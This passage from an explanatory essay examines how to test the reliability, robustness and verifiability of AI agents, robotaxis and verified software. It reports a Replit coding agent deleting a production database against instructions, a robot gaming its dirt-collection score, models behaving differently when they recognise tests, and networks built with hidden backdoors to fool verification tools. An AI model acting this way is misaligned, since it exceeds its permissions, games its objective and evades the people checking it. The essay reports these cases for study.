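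The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that an agent that passes meets the insurer's requirement. A good agent may also fail. One that errs once in 30,000 decisions easily meets the requirement but has only about a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to err less than once in about 584,000 decisions. The shop could choose a test that allows one failure, but it would then need about 47,400 runs.

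The calculation assumes the runs are independent. The shop could also reach 30,000 runs by sending 300 messages 100 times each. But if the agent always succeeds on some messages and always fails on others, repeating a message adds no information. The shop then has only 300 independent observations, and the bound is 1%.

The test conditions must also be representative of real use. If one order in a thousand is a gift and the testers left gifts out, an agent that gets every gift order wrong could still pass, even though its failure rate is ten times what the shop claims. A fraudster who searches for weaknesses deliberately makes real use differ from the tests. A model that can distinguish tests from real use may also behave differently in the two, in which case even a perfect sample of requests wouldn't show how it behaves in real use.

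Testers also have to notice the failures. If they miss half of them at random, the bound doubles to $6/n$. If they check the amount of each refund but never which account received it, no number of clean runs is evidence about misdirected payments. Finally, the agent must stay the same after the test, which is hard to ensure when suppliers keep updating their models.

### Failure rates too low to test

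A shop with 1,000 requests a day collects 30,000 runs in a month. Some systems have much stricter requirements. A common one in civil aviation is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that a system meets the requirement.

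Butler and Finelli of NASA made the same argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure gives a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

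Developers can try to shorten the wait by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. The waits grow because testing finds the frequent bugs early and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

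Developers can also run several separately written versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and do so independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But separate teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everyone. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers could try to measure how often the three versions fail together, but if the true rate were one in 10 million hours, they would have to wait more than 1,000 years on average to see one such failure.

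The argument is weaker for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. An agent that makes one important decision a day is closer to this case than flight-control software is, although each test of a language model takes longer than a tenth of a second.

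Later writers often cited Littlewood and Strigini as having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never proposed one. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. They also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about whether the test software was correct mattered more. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

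Self-driving cars illustrate these limits. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. In a 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which again follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

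Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes much longer. The relative error of a count shrinks with the square root of the count, so researchers would need to observe $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

A 2025 post on a safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects to the choice of 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. This is correct, but driving a fleet of that size is no longer testing before release. If the cars were about as dangerous as human drivers, the public would suffer the 96 deaths while researchers collected the data.

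Less severe events provide evidence sooner. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that driverless cars did at least as well. To draw a conclusion about deaths from the injury rate, researchers would have to assume that driverless cars have the same ratio of deaths to injuries as human drivers, but driverless cars may crash in different ways.

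### How much prior evidence can help

People rarely know nothing about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine what they believed beforehand with the test result. Littlewood and Strigini started with an observer who has no useful prior belief. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, this observer should give the system a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

of working for another $t$ hours. After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, and a 95% chance of only about 53. If people want to believe that a system will probably run for a million hours but can only test it for 1,000, Littlewood and Strigini found that they essentially have to believe it before the test begins.

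Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one. Conservative Bayesian methods ask for much less, such as the probability $\theta$ that the system never fails under its operating conditions. They then assume the worst distribution that is consistent with this belief. If the aim is to show that the failure rate is at most $b$, the worst case puts all the remaining probability just above $b$, where the system is unacceptable but most likely to pass the test. After $n$ clean runs,

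$$\Pr(p \le b) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

The table shows how many clean runs it takes to reach 95% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000.

| Prior confidence that the system never fails | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,400 |
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior evidence can therefore cut the testing needed by three quarters. With weak prior evidence, the conservative method requires more runs than the rule of three. The last row shows the danger of relying on prior confidence, because an engineer who is already 95% confident doesn't need to test anything, and the claim then depends entirely on that confidence.

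For the code that limits refunds, a formal proof could justify a high $\theta$. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating this kind of evidence as support for "probability of perfection". A high $\theta$ is harder to justify for a language model, because its output is partly random and it may have a tiny chance of making almost any mistake. The shop could instead claim to be 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The same method then requires about 8,300 clean runs, slightly more than for 90% confidence in perfection, but the 90% still has to be justified.

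A good track record is weaker evidence of a new product's reliability than people might expect. If a company's last ten products all met their reliability requirement, and nothing else is known, the standard estimate of the probability that the next one will is $(10+1)/(10+2)$, or about 92%. This assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. Strigini (2025) observed in a workshop talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, that expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities are often wrong, so anyone who uses one to set $\theta$ should allow for that possibility.

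### Forecasting rare language-model failures

A model that answers billions of requests a day will encounter situations that never came up in a test of a few thousand. Researchers have tried to predict failures in such situations from smaller samples, mainly by learning more from each request than whether one answer was acceptable.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 usually looks safe if testers try it once. The researchers then studied how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of requests increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one request in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they assume that

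$$-\ln Q(n) \;\approx\; C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, gives reasons to expect this pattern under fairly general conditions.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third as the requests become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one request in 10,000 will exceed $10^{-2.7}$, or about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 will exceed $10^{-1.8}$, or about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would probably have revealed nothing.

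In the main experiments, the researchers asked older Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

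The method of Jones and colleagues did better than a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the requests. The simpler method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

To save computing power, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts' average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

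Jones and colleagues assume that requests in testing and in real use come from the same distribution. They didn't study attackers who adapt to the model, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. The forecast also depends heavily on which requests are tested, because it uses only the ten worst. For example, a sample of 900 of the shop's orders has about a 41% chance of containing no gifts. If it has none, the ten worst requests will all be ordinary orders, and a curve fitted to them couldn't predict that the agent fails on every gift.

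### Estimating the risk of a single request

Forecasts like these need accurate elicitation probabilities, and estimating those can take many samples per request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models without using jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B was set to always output its most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

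Another model judged which answers were harmful, and the result depends heavily on that judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one of the 10,000 answers for 63% of requests, even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. The study's higher figures are therefore more uncertain than the sample size suggests.

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples with a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create a version that gives harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. Each harmful answer $x$ counts for

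$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is its probability under the original model and $q(x)$ its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives the same answers once in ten. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.001 / 500 = 10^{-4}$. With 500 samples from the original model, testers would see no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

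The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it almost never produces one of the original's harmful answers, a test will usually miss that answer and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so the shop couldn't use it on a model it rents through a remote service. And the estimate applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

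*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with even rarer events, with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the behaviour often find none and report an estimate of zero, which a developer could easily mistake for safety. Methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations tend to overestimate the probability. The paper proposes breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a probability of $10^{-8}$ could be the product of eight probabilities of 1 in 10, each of which testers can estimate from a manageable number of samples.

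*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to unfinished answers. Its method regularly moves computing power towards the answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. It samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need a second one that fails in the same ways. However, it uses the model's internal representations to decide which answers look promising, and a poor choice would lose much of the gain in efficiency.

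### When the test itself is faulty

All these calculations assume that the test measures failures correctly. But benchmarks contain errors, and one with errors in 1% of its answers can't establish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Programming benchmarks have had the same problem as τ-bench.

SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real software bugs and checks their solutions with automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the benchmark. It found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly could score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise their scores. Running the benchmark more times would not reduce either error. OpenAI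 concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Benchmarks can also become too easy, which is why METR doesn't trust its time horizons above 16 hours. If a suite had ten tasks longer than that and a model solved them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate on such tasks would still be 26%. A somewhat better model would get the same score. Adding long tasks is expensive because METR has to time human experts on each one.

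Even a sound benchmark's results depend on more than the model. Pan and colleagues note that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty, the software that runs the agents and the judge that scores them. They recommend stating the specific version of the test with every reported failure rate. Otherwise, the shop might think its agent had improved when only the judge had changed.

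### How updates weaken old evidence

The shop's 30,000 clean runs are evidence only about the version it tested. Pan and colleagues say that any change to the prompt, model, tools or workflow requires new tests of the affected parts.

Engineers can often work out which parts of a traditional program a change affects. This is much harder with a retrained neural network, because training can alter all its weights at once. Like the image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, a new version of a language model could match the old one on the shop's usual tests and fail on different requests.

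Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing a fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. To be confident that the repaired program is even as reliable as the old one, engineers have to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

Some of the old evidence may carry over. Suppose the shop was 95% confident in the old agent and has good reasons to be 95% confident that an update introduced no new failures. It can then be at least 90% confident in the new version. Each further update of this kind lowers that minimum by another five percentage points, so after ten updates without further testing, it is only 45%.

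The shop could start again after each update, but it might not have enough time. If the supplier changes the model every two weeks, each version handles only 14,000 requests. Even with no failures, that would support a bound of about 1 failure in 4,700 requests, less than half as strict as the insurer's requirement.

Replaying 30,000 old requests would be faster. But the shop would need to know the right decision for each one, and if its records were wrong once in 1,000 cases, staff would have to investigate about 30 false alarms. The test would also have to exclude any requests that the developers had used to correct the agent. The agent may pass those because someone fixed the specific mistakes, yet still fail on similar requests.

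Some agents make lasting changes to themselves as they gain experience. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each change as a repair that creates a new version, which then needs testing. If the refund agent changed itself every night, each version would handle only 1,000 requests, and a day without failures would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 1 in 330.

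## Why can a system have one property and lack the others?

A refund agent that passes 30,000 tests under ordinary conditions might still fail when the payment tool breaks, which would make it reliable but not robust. Another agent might be robust but unreliable because it is wrong a third of the time whether or not the tool works. The reasons a system can have one property without another vary from case to case, and some of the best evidence comes from robotaxis and compilers.

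### Robotaxis in a power cut

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On its safety page, Waymo reports that these cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had on similar streets. In San Francisco, the company counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 6.71 for human drivers. The human figure includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police, and the comparison leaves out freeways.

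The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found a smaller gap in the same direction. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. In San Francisco the difference was only 35%. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, found that the cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. If the requirement is to avoid crashes, the cars look reliable on city streets.

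On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 homes and businesses lost power and that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

Waymo's engineers had planned for dark traffic lights. The cars treat them as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go, and wait for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this had worked in smaller outages, and on the day of a large outage the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But they sent so many requests at once that the replies came late.

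A backlog can build quickly. Suppose 20 assistants each answer one request a minute. If the fleet sends five requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If an outage raises the rate to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. The sum $r(D) = \sum_x D(x)\,c(x)$ does not account for this delay if $x$ describes only one car's surroundings, because the chance of getting promptly through a dark intersection now also depends on how many other cars are asking for help.

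According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 pm, and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars.

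The city's account is harsher. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists at least 63 manual retrievals, a 40-minute delay to an ambulance, and cars in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold.

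The 1,593 stops may include cars stuck in traffic or behind other vehicles, so these figures don't give a failure rate for dark signals. If all of the stops had happened at dark signals, about 23% of the crossings would have involved a long stop, but the true share is probably lower.

Calling this fleet "reliable but not robust" is a problem because the two judgments use different requirements. The safety record counts crashes, whereas the complaints after the outage were mainly about blocked streets and unanswered calls. The cars may have been robust at avoiding crashes even during the outage. To judge whether they are normally reliable at keeping out of the way, we would need the number of long stops on an ordinary day, which Waymo gives the regulator in confidence. The company at first claimed confidentiality for the outage figures as well. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers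 and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes Waymo's representative as telling the commission only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders.

Long stops are probably rare in ordinary service. Waymo's cars make tens of thousands of trips a day in California, and the company says that remote assistants usually answer promptly. If long stops were normally as common as they were that evening, the company is unlikely to have suspended its service over them. The example therefore still holds, but there is much better evidence that the cars reliably avoid crashes than that they reliably avoid long stops.

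A long record of ordinary driving can't reveal this kind of weakness, just as the refund agent's average hardly shows its errors on gift orders. If a city had ten hours of widespread power cuts in three years of round-the-clock service and every trip during the cuts failed, $r(D_0)$ would fall by only 0.0004.

Stopping when unsure is a sensible rule for a single car, and it fits NIST's advice that a robust system should keep potential harm small in unexpected settings. But the stops themselves cause harm when hundreds of cars follow the rule on the same evening and share the same remote assistants.

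Waymo has since changed the procedure so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, and cars can then cross dark intersections without requesting confirmation, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The fleet can now handle large power cuts, but other conditions have since caused trouble. In May 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and in November it paused its San Francisco service when flooding there left cars stuck, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

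Waymo's cars also had trouble on freeways in the same month. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, sees a pattern in which the cars drive very well in normal conditions but struggle when something unexpected happens.

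### A steady average over erratic runs

An agent can be robust without being reliable if "robust" means that its performance hardly falls when conditions change, because its performance may have been poor to begin with.

Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of 100 refund requests, and a 69% chance when its tools keep timing out. It scores about 0.99 for fault robustness but only 0.16 for outcome consistency on the measures of Rabanser and colleagues. A customer who sends the same request twice has a 42% chance of getting two different answers.

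An agent can cope with tool failures and still give inconsistent results between runs because the two weaknesses have different causes. A timeout is a fault in a tool, and a few lines of code that retry the call will often deal with it. The variation between runs comes from the language model's choices, which retrying a tool doesn't affect. In the group's tests, most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed but often failed tasks they had solved in another run.

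Averages can also hide a change in which tasks an agent gets right. Given 100 requests, a perfectly consistent agent might decide the first 70 correctly and the last 30 wrongly. After a programmer renames some database fields, it gets requests 31 to 100 right and the first 30 wrong. Its accuracy is 70% both times, so its robustness score is a perfect 1, although the outcome has changed on 60 requests. A shop that had learned to send the last 30 to its staff would now be sending the wrong requests. Testers can catch this by comparing the results for each request as well as the averages.

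### A classifier that never changes its answer

An image classifier that labels every picture "frog" is perfectly robust around any single input, because that kind of robustness requires only that the answer stay the same when the image changes. This can be proved in one line, since the classifier ignores its input. But on a test with ten equally common labels, it is wrong 90% of the time.

A developer who cared only about the size of a robustness guarantee could end up with a useless classifier that gives every image the same label. In randomised smoothing, the guaranteed radius is $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $p$ is the share of noisy copies of an image that get the winning label. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so two images with 3,072 values can't be further apart than $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. If $\sigma = 100$, the network is labelling what is essentially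 static. If it calls three quarters of the noisy copies of one image "frog", the radius is $100 \times 0.674 \approx 67$. The guarantee then covers every possible image, so the smoothed classifier calls all of them frogs.

Researchers avoid this by counting an image only if its predicted label is both correct and provably stable. The frog classifier scores 10% on this measure.

A refund agent can score high on reliability while getting most requests wrong. Suppose 10% of the shop's requests deserve a refusal, and an agent refuses every request with a stated confidence of 10%. It is perfectly consistent, no rewording or tool failure changes its accuracy, and its confidence matches its accuracy on average. It would score 1 for consistency, 1 for robustness and 0.91 for predictability under the formulas of Rabanser and colleagues, for an overall reliability of 0.97. The best real agent on Princeton's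 list scores 0.87. The group publishes accuracy separately, so a careful reader wouldn't be misled, but a buyer who saw only the reliability column would choose the agent that refuses every request.

### Two agents with the same failure rate

Suppose the shop can choose between two refund agents, each of which makes one wrong decision in 100,000. The first runs on a model that the shop keeps unchanged on its own computers. The shop rents the second from a supplier that changes the model every few hours. The shop can run 30,000 tests on the first agent, but only 300 on the second before the next version arrives.

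If neither makes a mistake in its tests, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000 for the unchanged agent and 1 in 100 for the rented one. Suppose a wrong decision costs $50, the shop handles 1,000 requests a day, and either agent would save it $400 a day in wages. Each agent's mistakes would actually cost about 50 cents a day, but at the upper bound they would cost $5 a day with the unchanged agent and $500 with the rented one. A shop that deploys an agent only if it would save money at the upper bound must therefore reject the rented one, even though it would have worked just as well.

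This may be too cautious for a shop that can absorb a bad month, which might use its best estimate of the failure rate instead of the upper bound. After 300 clean runs, a standard estimate is $1/302$, or 0.33%, which would cost about $166 a day. At that rate, the rented agent is worth having. But if each mistake costs $500, the estimated loss rises to about $1,660 a day, compared with about $17 for the unchanged agent. Better evidence is worth most when mistakes are expensive. Rabanser and colleagues mention a mistake that must have been expensive, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

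Robotaxis give a real example of the same difficulty. American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the federal government, but not the miles the cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so IIHS could calculate its crash rate. The institute also identified ten Zoox crashes that people would normally have reported to the police, but without the mileage it couldn't tell whether ten was many or few. Zoox's cars might be as safe as Waymo's, but a city official deciding whether to admit both would have a crash rate only for Waymo.

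A system can become harder to verify by formal proof even when its behaviour doesn't change. Donaldson describes this problem in tools that leave the details of a proof to an automatic solver. If a programmer renames some variables or reorders the assertions, the solver may fail to find a proof that it found the day before. The program with renamed variables works exactly as it did before, but its owner temporarily can't prove it. Developers at Amazon Web Services have reported that verified code stopped passing verification after small, seemingly unrelated edits.

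The same gap makes it hard to compare small networks with large ones. A frontier language model may well be more dependable at its own task than the tiny vision transformers that verification tools can handle, but we can't use those tools to find out.

### Proven systems that failed

Researchers have gone looking for verified systems in which the proof's assumptions don't hold, and have found quite a few.

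CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C source code into processor instructions. According to Donaldson, it has about 42,000 lines, of which some 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define what programs in the various languages mean, and 32,000 are the proof. The proof shows, roughly, that the translated program behaves as the original did. It assumes the definitions are correct and covers only the verified parts of the compiler.

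*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert and its unverified competitors on huge numbers of randomly generated programs, and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs across all the compilers. Six of the CompCert bugs produced code that silently gave wrong results, for example by treating a comparison of signed numbers as unsigned. All six were in the front end, which first reads and interprets the source code and which the proof did not yet cover. CompCert's developers responded by extending the verified part.

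Another problem was that CompCert's formal model of the processor omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in one type of instruction. CompCert therefore produced some invalid instructions, but they did little harm because the next program in the chain rejected them.

Every compiler tested except CompCert had bugs in its middle part, which rearranges code to make it faster. CompCert's proof covered that part, and about six years of processor time spent testing its development version turned up no wrong results. This is unusually good evidence that a proof achieved what it was meant to.

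Distributed systems, in which several computers have to keep a shared record consistent, show much the same pattern. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proven part to the network, disk and operating system, while others were in the specifications or verification tools. In one system, a duplicated network message could make the computers' records inconsistent, because the proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice. The group also searched for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none. Those rules are notoriously hard to get right, so the proofs had removed the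 bugs that programmers would have struggled most to find by other means.

With neural networks, the weak assumption is often that computers calculate exactly. Take the sum

$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216.$$

The exact value of (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 is 1. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, the answer is 0, because the format has no number between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 and the computer rounds the bracket down. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Someone could build a network that contains this sum and behaves well whenever the result is 1. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would then cover only the good behaviour, while the network people run would do something else.

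Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) carried out an attack of this kind in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. They used rounding errors to hide a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes a network's answers, from a verification tool that was supposed to give exact results. Adding tiny random changes to the network's weights defeated their attack, but they suspected that other attacks would work.

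A verification tool can wrongly certify a network as robust even without sabotage. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) took ordinary trained image classifiers and adjusted test images until the proof of robustness only just held. Close to that boundary, they found altered images that the classifiers labelled differently, although the tool had ruled this out.

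Some verification tools rigorously account for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this isn't enough, because such a tool bounds a network's exact output, not the output a particular computer will produce. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour in response, and these networks misled every tool the researchers tested.

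Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted a counterexample if it broke the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. In principle, one tool could therefore prove a requirement while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. Ladner and colleagues explain that the 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs. If a counterexample's output falls outside the stated limits by up to 0.0001, the tool that produced it still gets its points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

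A safety margin solves much of the rounding problem for a network that wasn't designed to fool the verification tool. Suppose the tool proves that the score for "cat" exceeds every other score by at least $m$ on all the altered images. If rounding can never change the difference between two scores by as much as $m$, the label will still be "cat" on the real machine. Someone still has to establish a bound on the rounding errors on that machine, and for a large network this bound may exceed any margin the tool can prove.

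### When one property does bring another

The properties aren't completely independent. If the set of changed conditions $U$ also contains the ordinary conditions $D_0$, the worst case can't be better than the ordinary one:

$$\min_{D \in U} r(D) \;\le\; r(D_0).$$

An agent that decides at least 99% of requests correctly under every condition in $U$ is therefore at least 99% reliable on ordinary days. This inference holds when robustness is measured by the floor, meaning the lowest accuracy across $U$, but not when it is measured by how far accuracy falls from its ordinary level. The agent that drops from 70% to 69% has a small fall but is correct only 70% of the time on ordinary days. A small fall does guarantee a high floor if reliability is also high.

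Reliability also brings a little robustness. Suppose the agent's chance of success on each kind of request stays the same, and no kind becomes more than $k$ times as common as it was. Then the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of $k$:

$$1 - r(D) \;=\; \sum_x D(x)\,\big(1 - c(x)\big) \;\le\; k \sum_x D_0(x)\,\big(1 - c(x)\big) \;=\; k\,\big(1 - r(D_0)\big).$$

Disputed requests rose from 5% to 30% of the total after Christmas, so $k$ was 6. An agent that had been wrong 1% of the time could then be wrong at most 6% of the time, and the actual figure was about 3.4%. The bound is useless for situations that almost never occurred before, because $k$ is then very large. It also fails if the chance of success itself changes, as it did for Waymo's cars once the remote assistants fell behind.

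A sound proof brings the proven property wherever its assumptions are true. If they are only usually true, the proof still gives a bound. The system can violate the requirement only when at least one assumption is false, so

$$1 - r(D) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{an assumption is false under } D).$$

Suppose the shop has proved that its agent pays no refund more than 30 days after delivery, assuming that the recorded delivery date is right and that the payment tool works as documented. If the date is wrong for 2% of orders and the tool malfunctions on 0.1% of payments, the agent breaks the rule on at most 2.1% of requests, whether or not the two kinds of error are independent. The shop can therefore limit how often the agent breaks the rule by checking the database and the payment tool instead of the language model, which is probably easier.

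The properties therefore differ in scope (which conditions a claim covers), degree (how well the system must perform) or evidence (what anyone can establish, and on what assumptions).

| Combination | Case | What separates the properties |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable but not robust | Waymo's cars, with few crashes in ordinary service and 1,593 long stops in one power cut | Scope: widespread power cuts hardly count in an average over ordinary driving |
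| Robust but not reliable | An agent that succeeds 70% of the time normally and 69% with failing tools, with different results on each run | Degree: a small fall says nothing about the starting level |
| Robust and verifiable but useless | A classifier that always answers "frog" | Degree: a stable answer doesn't have to be right |
| Reliable and robust but not verifiable | A rented agent that changes before anyone can test it enough | Evidence: 300 clean runs can't show what 30,000 can |
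| Formally proven but failing in use | CompCert's front end | Scope: the proof didn't cover that part |
| Formally proven but failing in use | Verified distributed systems | Evidence: assumptions about the network, disk and operating system were false |
| Formally proven but failing in use | Verified image classifiers | Evidence: the proof assumed exact arithmetic, and computers round |

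## Can a system meet all three requirements and still pursue the wrong goal?

Waymo's stalled cars and CompCert's bugs were failures to do what their makers asked. A system can also do exactly what its makers asked and still do something nobody wants. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again, which they took from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

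Suppose a room contains 100 grams of dirt, and a robot's score is the number of grams it collects. The robot scores 100 if it cleans the floor and stops, but 2,000 if it keeps dumping the dirt back on the floor and collects it 20 times in all. It can do this every day, on carpet as well as on tiles, and its owner can check the total with a kitchen scale. Judged by its score, the robot is reliable, robust and easy to verify, even though it keeps making the floor dirty again.

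The remedy is to score how clean the floor is instead. This rules out the dumping, but the robot could now score well by blocking the kitchen door so that nobody walks in with dirty shoes. The owner would have to notice this and add another condition.

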